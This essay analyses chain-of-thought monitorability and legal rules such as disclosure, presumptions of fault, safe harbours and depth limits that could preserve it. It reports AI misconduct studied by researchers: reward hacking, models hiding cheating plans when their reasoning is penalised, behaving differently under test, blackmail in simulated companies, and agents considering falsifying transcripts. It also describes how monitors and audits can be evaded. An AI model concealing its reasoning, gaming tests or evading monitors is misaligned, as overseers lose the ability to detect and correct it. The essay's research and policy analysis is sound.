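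The main objection is that behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues themselves report evidence for this. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Other researchers have trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. The bracket circuit shows a more ordinary weakness. A model could pass every test with short lists and still fail on a very long one, which only someone who understood the mechanism would think to try.

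Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. The argument against requiring insight into a model is convincing for a tool that reads scans, because doctors can later find out whether each patient was ill, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that might be hiding what it can do. Licensing each use might also have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during the developer's own testing.

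### Reading activations as well as words

Researchers can look for such hidden aims by reading a model's activations directly. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that scores a weighted sum of the activations. To build one for test tampering, a developer would record a model's activations while it cheated and while it worked honestly, then find the weights that best separate the two. The probe might flag the tampering even if the agent described its change as cleanup.

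Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which a model's activations revealed hazards better than its answers did, with a gap of 53 percentage points. They use this to argue that understanding a model isn't enough to correct it. But the gap is encouraging for monitoring, because the activations contained information about hazards that the answers left out.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can find information that the model isn't using. An agent might represent tampering because it is inclined to tamper, or because it has just read an instruction not to. Madsen and colleagues also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, find different features when retrained from a different random start. Guide Labs sells an alternative to these methods, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is a real problem that probes can't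 easily distinguish information the model uses from information that is merely present.

The two kinds of monitoring could therefore work well together. If a chain-of-thought monitor misses 30% of harmful actions and a probe misses 40%, together they would miss only 12% if their failures are unrelated. If the probe also misses every case the chain-of-thought monitor misses, the combination still misses 30%. A person can also read the chain of thought to help judge whether the probe's alarm makes sense.

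Sparse models might eventually help too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception, which would take less work than interpreting everything a frontier model does.

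Replacing the chain of thought altogether would be much harder. A probe looks for a specific kind of misbehaviour, such as test tampering, while a person reading an agent's reasoning may notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can also use readable reasoning to find the examples of misbehaviour they need to train a probe, so good probes would be harder to build if developers lost the chain of thought first.

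## How could penalties on opacity backfire?

A penalty on opacity rewards developers whose systems appear readable, even if those systems are no easier to oversee. Developers could supply innocent-looking explanations of a system that remains opaque, train the system to write reasoning that looks good, or keep fewer records that somebody might use against them. Experiments show that misleading explanations and reasoning are both feasible. The evidence on record-keeping is less direct and comes mostly from lawsuits over deleted chats and from American pollution law.

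### Innocent explanations of biased models

Fairwashing means promoting the false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company whose customers complain that its model is unfair and demand to know how it works. The researchers trained one model to predict people's incomes and another to predict reoffending, then searched for short lists of rules that mostly matched each model's predictions but looked fairer.

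The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The income model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best list of rules had a gap of about 6 points, yet it matched the model's predictions for 91% of people. The reoffending model had a gap of 17 points between racial groups, while its rules had a gap of 8 points and matched 75% of its predictions. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most influential input to the original income model and the least influential in the rules. The researchers also found an explanation with no measured unfairness for each of 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the income model.

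A company could publish the income rules and truthfully say that they matched its model nine times in ten. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that a misleading explanation built to justify a model's decisions about one group of people can also justify its later decisions about other people, and can work for other models. They concluded that regulators would have difficulty detecting such explanations in practice.

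In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested two popular tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision. They built models that decided purely by race or gender, and showed that a dishonest company could make both tools give innocuous explanations for those decisions. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and they can use tools of this kind to produce them.

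Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations can fail even when they are honest. When engineers debug their own model, everyone wants the most useful explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue wants one that nobody can contest. The bank can usually choose from many explanations, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. On a standard set of German credit data, they found more than 100 different changes that would each have reversed the decision for a typical applicant. The bank could tell an applicant to earn more or to borrow for longer, depending on which answer caused it less trouble, and both answers would be accurate.

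They recommend that an examiner ignore the company's explanations and test the system's decisions directly. They think a legislature that is unwilling to give the company any discretion has to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They know of no research on how reliable interpretable models are when the company has an interest in misleading people.

Direct testing has limits too. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how far a company could change its model after passing an audit while still giving the same answers for everyone the auditor had checked. The gap between two groups can grow by at least

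(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *N* is the number of decisions that the company could change to widen the gap, *B* is the number the auditor checked, and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. It could widen the gap by approving the 500 refused men and refusing the 500 approved women, so *N* is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 people, the gap could reach 80 percentage points. If the auditor checks 800, it could still reach 20.

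This is a worst case, in which the company can build any model and the auditor never sees the one in use. In the paper's experiments with real models, the company had less freedom. A regulator could also reduce the risk by running unannounced tests on the system in use and repeating them after updates.

### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

The fairwashing experiments concerned explanations produced after a decision. A chain of thought is different, because the model writes it before answering and may need it to reach the answer. But OpenAI and several other developers show users a summary instead of the raw text. The summary plays no part in producing the answer, so a developer could make it more reassuring without making the model less capable.

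In the earlier example of Eva Gruber's burst pipe, the heating agent's raw reasoning could show that it had turned off the frost protection to meet its savings target. A summary might say only that the agent had reviewed the heating settings and found a way to meet the target. That would be true, but it would omit Gruber's best evidence.

Publishing the raw text could make things worse. The Frontier Model Forum and Korbak and colleagues both expect that developers would then tidy it up. Korbak and colleagues think developers would do this to "look safe" and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational risks. With a summary, a developer can show customers something polite and leave the original alone, so summaries do little harm unless a court or regulator accepts them as the record. Confidential access to the raw text would solve that problem, but a developer that expects a court to read the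 text still has a reason to care what it says.

### Why rewarding clean reasoning weakens it as evidence

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training by cheating, for example by making tests pass without fixing the program. When the researchers penalised models for showing an intention to cheat in their chain of thought, the models learned to hide that intention and kept cheating, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

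A model rewarded only for its final answers gains nothing directly by omitting a plan to cheat from its written reasoning. If the developer also penalises incriminating text, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the plan or by not writing it down. The reasoning looks innocent either way, so reading it no longer reveals much about whether the model cheated.

The loss can be severe. Bakker and Anwar trained a small model under this kind of pressure on programming tasks and then checked its work with tests it had not seen. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught only 1.4% of its cheating.

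A developer can cause similar damage by grading only the answers, because the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a second way this can happen. Answers tend to resemble the reasoning that precedes them, so a model penalised for certain content in its answers may learn to avoid reasoning that leads to it. For instance, if the developer penalises answers that mention cheating, the model may stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning too, but still cheat.

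Human raters can add to the pressure. Korbak and colleagues point out that if raters see the chain of thought while judging answers, their reactions to it may influence later training, even if the software that calculates rewards never reads it.

Some pressure on a chain of thought does less harm. Developers often reward shorter reasoning to save money, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three ways of doing so on three small open models. One of their tests measured whether a monitor could tell that a user's known opinions had influenced the answer. No model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though some chains of thought were 70% shorter.

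Extreme shortening was more harmful. In another test, a medical question included a false hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. With the tightest length limit, one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In 37% of its responses, up from 11%, the chain of thought mentioned the colleagues only as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached on clinical grounds. Nobody had rewarded the model for hiding the influence. Rewarding brevity therefore carries some risk, though it doesn't give the model a direct incentive to conceal things, as rewarding clean content does.

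### Accidental training on the reasoning

Developers have also exposed chains of thought to rewards by mistake. The error that affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research describes an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end. Opus 4's reasoning was exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether staff should avoid training on it. Redwood estimates that the company could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks.

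OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought when it built software to scan past training runs for this error. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research reports that one affected grader, a language model that scores the trained model's work, handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

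Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. But the training involved so many attempts that an effect too small to detect in the grader could have changed what the model wrote. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to leave out signs of misaligned goals or other worrying thoughts. A general score could miss such a change if those thoughts were already rare. The reviewer also said the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

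Spillover from training on a model's answers may be a bigger problem than accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because they don't separate thinking from answering very clearly, so training on the answers affects both. A law that banned only direct grading of the chain of thought would not prevent this.

### What happens if the law penalises the text

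Suppose a regulator fines a developer $10,000 each time an agent's chain of thought contains a plan to cheat. The developer's agents cheat 1,000 times a month and write down the plan in 600 of those cases, so the monthly fines come to $6 million. If the developer halves the cheating, it pays $3 million. If it instead trains the agents to stop mentioning their plans, and the plan appears in only 14 of the 1,000 cases, it pays $140,000. The agents still cheat 1,000 times a month, and the developer has lost its best way of noticing it.

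A developer could choose a less candid model without meaning to deceive anyone. If it trains five versions and releases the one that attracts the fewest fines, it may have picked the least candid. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers that use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. A fine for the cheating itself, based on evidence such as tests the agent hasn't seen, would avoid much of the problem, because leaving the cheating out of the agent's stated reasoning would not reduce the fine.

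Further training can repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar gave their concealing model the training described earlier, which rewards reasoning that helps predict the output. The monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, since the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a comparison model whose reasoning was about as long. But the monitor still missed more than six in ten cases, so preventing the problem would be much better than trying to repair it.

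Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to describe how hints and other added information affected their answers. One of their three methods used language models to judge the chain of thought and rewarded disclosure. This resembles the practice Baker and colleagues warned about, except that their concern was with rewarding a chain of thought for looking clean. All three methods generally improved measured monitorability.

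A regulator would need to be careful with such measurements. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it, and a monitor flags 60% of the answers given with the hint as influenced. At least half of those answers depended on the hint:

(80 − 40) / 80 = 50%

Suppose that out of 100 answers, a hint caused 50 and a monitor flagged 60. The monitor may have caught all 50, or only 10 while raising 50 false alarms, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Fu and colleagues show that a common measure gives the upper limit. In one of their comparisons, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6. If a law rewarded only the upper figure, a developer could get credit for training that had made monitoring worse.

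### Could law-following AI reward simulated compliance?

The same difficulty arises when the law targets behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed law-following AI, agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their users. Regulators could require developers to show that an agent meets this standard before anyone uses it for high-risk work. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the idea is legally workable but risks "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law under evaluation and behaves differently once oversight weakens. Liability rules could then reward developers whose agents only appear to follow the law.

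Hernandez Delgado cites an Anthropic study of 16 leading models in simulated companies. When the researchers threatened to replace a model or gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's, every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Telling the models not to do these things only partly helped. In another study, 5 of 25 models responded measurably differently to harmful requests when the requests seemed to be part of a test than when they seemed to come from ordinary use. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier in artificial situations, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is today.

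Some evidence points the other way. When researchers gave eight models 322 requests that would have violated the laws of war, most of the models refused more than 90% of them. Hernandez Delgado finds this encouraging but notes that the violations were obvious and undisguised. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves accept that current training methods cannot reliably produce law-following agents.

Hernandez Delgado's remedies include repeated tests in varied situations, monitoring after release, and the power to restrict an agent that breaks the law. They fit how law treats people, since legal systems don't assume that everyone will obey. Readable reasoning could also help. In the Anthropic study, models often wrote that an action was wrong and then chose it anyway. If a regulator punished developers for such passages, developers would have a reason to train models not to write them, which would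 remove some of the clearest evidence that an agent was only pretending to behave well.

### Readable reasoning as evidence against its developer

Even a developer that doesn't interfere with the reasoning may not want to keep logs of it. In American civil litigation, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Suppose an agent writes, "This may lock customers out of their accounts, but the deadline is today," and a monitor flags the line. A claimant could use the log to show that the company had a warning and ignored it.

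Claimants already use ordinary chat records this way. In *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

American law does not generally require a company to create such records or keep them indefinitely. The duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic information that a party should have kept is lost because the party did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to make up for the harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side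 of the information before it can tell a jury to presume the information was unfavourable or decide the whole case against that party.

In *Epic Games v Google*, the judge applied Rule 37(e) because Google had let its employees decide whether to save internal chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Epic won. But that lawsuit was already under way, whereas a developer that routinely deletes chains of thought after three days, before anybody expects a dispute, would usually face no sanction. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under a three-day policy much of the agents' reasoning could have been deleted by then.

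A court can override a deletion policy once a case has begun. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright claim against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its general duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. The dispute was about chats rather than chains of thought, but it showed developers that they may have to give an opponent's lawyers any text they store.

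Courts can even require a company to start saving data it doesn't normally keep. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-search website, to preserve data that had passed only briefly through its servers' memory. A judge could similarly order a company to save an agent's reasoning, but the order would come too late to save the reasoning from the accident that led to the lawsuit.

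### How a log can cancel the penalty

In the earlier calculation of a developer's choice, a presumption of fault raised the chance of liability from 20% to 70% for an opaque design and left it at 20% for a legible one. A readable log could change the figure for the legible design. Suppose again that either design has a 2% chance of causing harm and that damages are normally $1 billion. Suppose also that the court adds $500 million in punitive damages if the log shows that staff ignored a warning.

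| Design and records | Chance of liability after harm | Damages | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, with a presumption of fault | 70% | $1 billion | $14 million |
| Legible, logs deleted | 20% | $1 billion | $4 million |
| Legible, logs help claimants prove fault | 70% | $1 billion | $14 million |
| Legible, logs also show an ignored warning | 70% | $1.5 billion | $21 million |

If the logs help claimants as much as the presumption does, the developer no longer saves anything by choosing the legible design. If the logs also lead to punitive damages, the legible design costs $7 million more. Monitoring could offset this by preventing accidents, but only if it cut the chance of harm by a third, from 2% to about 1.3%.

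These sums are small compared with a fine imposed before any accident, which had an expected cost of $270 million in the earlier example. The added liability from keeping logs is therefore unlikely to outweigh the incentive created by a fine that large, but it could easily outweigh the incentive created by a penalty that works only through lawsuits, such as the presumption in the EU's Product Liability Directive. It also gives the developer a reason to delete logs, since deletion costs almost nothing and in this example saves up to $17 million in expected liability. If a law rewarded legible designs without requiring anyone to keep the text, companies could build systems that write readable reasoning and then promptly delete that reasoning.

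Logs can also clear a developer. Suppose a court holds the developer liable in 90% of cases where the log is incriminating and 10% of cases where it shows that the agent acted reasonably. Keeping logs then leaves the developer better off than the 70% presumption unless more than three-quarters of its logs are incriminating. Careful companies would therefore have good reason to keep their logs, but leaving the choice to developers is risky because careless companies would have good reason to delete theirs.

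### What pollution audits suggest about protecting records

Legislators could try to remove the fear of litigation by protecting the records. American states tried this with environmental audits, in which a company checks its own sites for breaches of pollution law. An audit can find a leak early, but it also gives prosecutors and neighbours a list of violations. In 1993 Oregon passed the first audit privilege law, which let a company withhold its audit report from a court, and many other states followed. Some states also offered immunity from penalties for violations that a company found, reported and corrected. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege and offered reduced penalties instead.

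Privilege does not seem to have achieved much. A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws had led factories to do more audits or disclose more violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 paper by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically relatively minor and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions.

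Immunity looks more promising, at least alongside active enforcement. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Facilities that reported may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

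A privilege would probably do more harm in AI than it did in pollution law. An inspector can test a river without seeing the factory's audit, but nobody outside the developer can reconstruct an agent's reasoning without the log. If the manufacturer of Gruber's heating agent could withhold the log as privileged, she would be little better off than if the agent had been opaque. Reducing fines for developers that keep their logs and report what they find would leave the log available to her. The lower fines would not reduce the damages she could claim, but in the example above, cutting the developer's expected fines by $17 million would offset the extra liability from the logs.

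## Which rule would reward real monitorability?

A rule would reward real monitorability if the penalty depended on how much misbehaviour an independent monitor could catch in tests the developer had not seen. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly that. Under the lighter options, developers would publish evidence, which would inform outsiders but may not change any designs. Restricting the designs themselves, as the heavier options do, could change what developers build without making it easier to monitor.

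| Rule | What someone measures | What a developer loses by failing | Easiest way to game it | Named proponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norms | Whatever the developer chooses | Reputation | Invoke an exception | Yes |
| Disclosure | Reasoning quality, monitor performance, architecture | Reputation, or a fine if the law requires disclosure | Pick a flattering test | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption of fault | Results of independent tests | An easier defence in court | Train for the tests | Only for related rules |
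| Safe harbour | Whether the developer kept and shared the raw reasoning | Reduced fines | Keep text that reveals little | Apparently none |
| Purchasing conditions | Minimum test scores | Government contracts | Sell the government a separate model | Yes |
| Depth limit | Opaque serial depth | Permission to train or sell | Improve unwritten reasoning within the limit | Apparently none |
| Architecture ban | Type of design | Permission to train or sell | Build something just outside the definition | Only for a conditional version |

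### Voluntary norms

In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms similar to those Korbak and colleagues had requested six months earlier. It said developers should publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, and use monitorability scores to guide technical decisions. For example, a developer might reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

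Nobody checks whether developers comply with the norms, and a developer that wants to avoid them would rarely need to break them. The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations could override its advice. For example, it says future research might show that process supervision, which rewards a model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer, is the right approach even if it makes the model harder to monitor.

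In September, OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, measured and published the decline in Astra's monitorability, in line with the first norm, but released the model anyway. In April, the company had promised to keep reporting such results for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remained an important layer in its safety strategy, but OpenAI itself decides whether that is still the case.

### Publishing the evidence

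Davies and Guest (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked developers to let qualified outsiders read raw chains of thought and to report four indicators:

- **Naturalness:** whether the text is still in language that people can read.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.
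- **Detection:** how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

In a November update under the same title, Davies and Bearman (2026) added details of the model's architecture, because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere.

Evaluators need several tests of faithfulness. Besides planting hints, they can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. They can also paraphrase the reasoning. If the model does worse with the paraphrase, the original wording may have carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

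The indicators came from a list of 21 candidates, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5 on how informative each was, whether outsiders could verify it, and three other criteria. Whether a developer had put training pressure on the chain of thought scored 5 for informativeness but only 1 for verifiability. Such pressure is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. Outsiders can't check for it, so a law that penalised it would have to rely on the developer's own records or on employees willing to speak up. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the scores involved considerable judgement, so close rankings don't mean much.

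The original audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported everything on the list, though each item was reported by at least one of them. By mid-October, all three reported uplift fully and the other items partly. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare, because the companies use different tasks and metrics.

Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but not which tests they should run. This lets developers adopt better methods as they appear and makes it harder to train a model for one benchmark. But it also lets a developer choose a flattering comparison, such as judging Astra only by chains of thought of equal length. A law could reduce this problem by requiring one common test alongside the developer's preferred ones. Reporting several indicators also helps, because if a developer improved its faithfulness scores while its monitor missed more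 harm, its published results would visibly conflict.

Disclosure puts some reputational pressure on developers. Astra's results attracted wide criticism, including from a US senator, but Davies and Bearman infer from the model's release that this pressure alone may not be enough. If disclosure were compulsory, a regulator could also fine a company for a false or missing report, as the European Commission already can in some cases. The fine would punish concealment, but a company that reported accurately could still build an opaque model.

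### Verified reports on architecture

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would extend disclosure to unreleased models. Companies would report the range of opaque serial depths across all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes, partly because it is cheaper to abandon a bad design early.

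Redwood suggests stating depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. If a company reported 2.5 times the depth of the largest Gemma 3 model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured, readers could calculate a depth of about 29,000 steps. They can't do this with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4 because GPT-4's depth is secret.

An outside evaluator could check the report by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements, without seeing the architecture. About every six months, independent experts would also review the company's unredacted evidence on monitorability, run their own experiments and publish their findings. The company would also publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

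Depth can miss some opaque communication, because agents that share parts of their stored intermediate results may exchange a lot of information while the depth hardly rises. Redwood Research therefore also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate. As an alternative measure, it suggests comparing a model's ability without a chain of thought to its overall ability. Suppose a 10-point rise in overall ability has usually come with a 6-point rise in ability without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raises overall ability by 10 points and ability without a chain of thought by 15, it probably makes unwritten reasoning unusually easy.

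A company could still game the proposal by keeping a prototype just below the capability threshold. Refusing to take part would also have no legal consequences unless a legislature made the reports compulsory.

### A presumption that developers can rebut

A court could presume that the developer of a harmful AI system was at fault unless independent tests had shown that the system was monitorable. Nobody seems to have proposed this exact rule, but it closely resembles Bathaee's sliding scale of liability and the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. The directive's withdrawal is disputed again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for liability legislation.

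To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to show that an independent evaluator had tested the version that caused the harm, and that a monitor had caught enough of the misbehaviour in those tests. If it did, the claimant would have to prove fault in the usual way. Hugging Face, for instance, could still argue that OpenAI was careless because it had a working monitor and didn't turn it on.

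The presumption would not depend on what the agent wrote about its intentions. This avoids the problem with fining developers for incriminating reasoning, which rewards them for training models to leave it out. A model that hid its plans should do worse on these tests, because the monitor would miss more of those plans.

OpenAI said in April that it had released most of its monitorability test data and scoring code, so outside evaluators could build on them. But developers can train on published tests, so evaluators would also need new ones. A developer could also submit its model at a setting where it thinks at length, then sell it at a faster setting where it writes much less reasoning, so the tests would have to cover the settings customers use.

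The rule's main weakness is that it adds too little to the cost of opacity. In the earlier example, a presumption of fault added only $10 million to the expected cost of an opaque design that earned an extra $200 million. Under the kind of strict liability Porcaro favours, courts would not have to settle the argument over tests, but developers would still not pay for harm that nobody traces to them.

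### A safe harbour for keeping the record

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it meets set conditions. Under this one, a regulator would reduce the fines of a developer that kept its agents' raw chains of thought for a fixed period and gave them to investigators after an accident. Victims could still claim damages and use the record as evidence. Apparently nobody has proposed such a rule for chains of thought, but American environmental regulators do something similar for companies that report their own violations.

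Storage would cost very little. If a developer's agents carry out a billion tasks a day and write 5,000 tokens on each, they produce 20 terabytes of text a day, at about 4 bytes per token. Keeping 90 days of text would take 1,800 terabytes, which would cost $36,000 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the reasoning may repeat what customers told the agent. A legislature could start with agents that developers run internally, which handle less customer data and have caused some of the worst incidents.

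A safe harbour would remove much of the reason to delete logs, but a developer could qualify by preserving text that reveals almost nothing. The rule therefore works best alongside monitorability tests. An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the logs. The developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside party, which would expose later changes without disclosing the text. This would not stop an agent from falsifying its transcript before the developer recorded it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack considered doing.

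### Conditions on government purchasing

A government could refuse to buy AI systems that fall below a minimum monitorability score. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has suggested this as one way for governments to influence developers. The purchasing agency would set the condition and could hire an independent laboratory to run the tests.

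How much a developer loses depends on how profitable the contract is. If government work brings in $100 million of profit and the opaque design earns an extra $200 million elsewhere, the developer will give up the contract. If the work brings in $250 million, it might switch to a more readable design. It could also build a separate model for the government, but that wouldn't be worthwhile if training one costs $1 billion. A developer that already sells several models can avoid that expense by offering an older, more readable one.

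The government can also pay the monitorability tax itself. A department that checks benefit claims overnight could reasonably buy a small model that thinks for longer, the kind OpenAI found easier to monitor. Requiring such a model in the contract would protect the department but leave the developer free to use an opaque model for its own research.

### A limit on depth, or a ban

Nobody appears to be campaigning for a fixed legal limit on opaque serial depth, but suppose a law set one at 20,000 steps, a little above the deepest open models that Sheffield and colleagues found. The hypothetical model with 100 layers, each adding 90 steps, would comply if half of its layers ran three times, for a depth of (50 + 50 × 3) × 90 = 18,000. Running those layers four times would raise the depth to 22,500 and exceed the limit.

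An inspector with access to a model's design could check fairly easily whether it exceeds the limit, and a developer that exceeded it could lose permission to train or sell the model. The limit would guard against extreme designs, but OpenAI's findings on pretraining suggest that models could keep getting harder to monitor without exceeding it.

A ban on named architectures would be even cruder. It could forbid models that loop only modestly and are no deeper than ordinary ones, and it would encourage developers to build equally opaque architectures under other names.

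Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind favour a more flexible approach in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, and want developers that move away from chains of thought to show that monitorability has not suffered. This would suit O'Keefe and Winter's principle that gains in capability should not reduce scrutability. It also rightly makes the legal question whether people can still monitor the system. But the developer would have to prove this, so it must not be allowed to choose the tests.

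### How the size of the tax decides who has to act

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for IAPS, Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) treat the problem as one of coordination. Everyone might benefit if developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer may fear that its rivals won't. The remedy depends on the size of the monitorability tax. If the tax is small compared with the benefit to society, voluntary agreements between companies may be enough. A larger tax may require national law, and if it is large enough to drive development abroad or leave domestic companies behind, countries may need a treaty.

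A variation on the earlier race between two companies shows why agreements are fragile. Each earned $500 million a year with legible models. If only one switched to an opaque model, it earned $600 million, and if both did, they earned $510 million each. The companies therefore have no commercial reason to agree to stay legible, because both earn more if both switch. Now suppose that a company with an opaque model also loses $50 million a year because it finds faults later. If both switch, each earns $460 million, so an agreement to stay legible is worth $40 million a year to each.

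A company that breaks the agreement earns $550 million a year until its rival finds out and does the same. If that takes a year, the cheater gains $50 million and then loses $40 million a year, so within two more years it is worse off than if it had kept its word. If that takes five years, the cheater gains $250 million before the losses begin. An agreement between companies therefore depends on quick detection, even when they all want it to work.

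Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping reasoning monitorable. Delaney and his colleagues asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient opaque reasoning would be by the time AI matched human abilities. The typical guess was ten times, though answers varied enormously. Delaney thought coordination might fail if the gain exceeded about three times. The *SMELT* paper estimates savings of 6.8% to 18%, which would make training only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient. Company agreements or national laws could plausibly hold if developers want only modest looping, but even a treaty might fail if the guess of ten times is right.

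### Checking compliance

Delaney and colleagues outline ways to verify compliance with company agreements, national laws and treaties, and want governments to build the infrastructure for this before they need it. Verification is difficult because a company must prove something about a design it wants to keep secret.

Davies and Bearman report that several developers have already shared internal models and raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to an evaluator's risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak. Davies and Bearman suggest repeating their audit with evaluators who work inside the companies, or with an officially recognised verification organisation.

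Physical evidence could supplement interviews. An ordinary model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion active parameters used 800 billion operations per token instead of the expected 200 billion, an inspector could suspect that it was running its layers about four times. There might be an innocent explanation, so the measurement would justify only a closer look. But it could still help under a treaty, where a government may not trust interviews with another country's engineers.

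### Internal models, open models and foreign rivals

Purchasing conditions and a bar on sale apply only when a company sells a model, so they miss models that the company uses only internally. A presumption of fault would cover internal models, but only after they had harmed someone and the victim had found out who was responsible. To cover them earlier, a legislature would have to regulate training or internal use. A depth limit could do this, and Redwood's reports would if they were compulsory.

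A country can require anyone who sells there to meet its standards, as the EU does, but it has little power over what a foreign company trains and uses in its own country. A rule based on sales therefore covers foreign products but not models used only inside a company. A rule based on training would cover those internal models, but only domestic ones. A country would need both rules to cover foreign products and domestic internal models, and it would need a treaty to cover foreign internal models.

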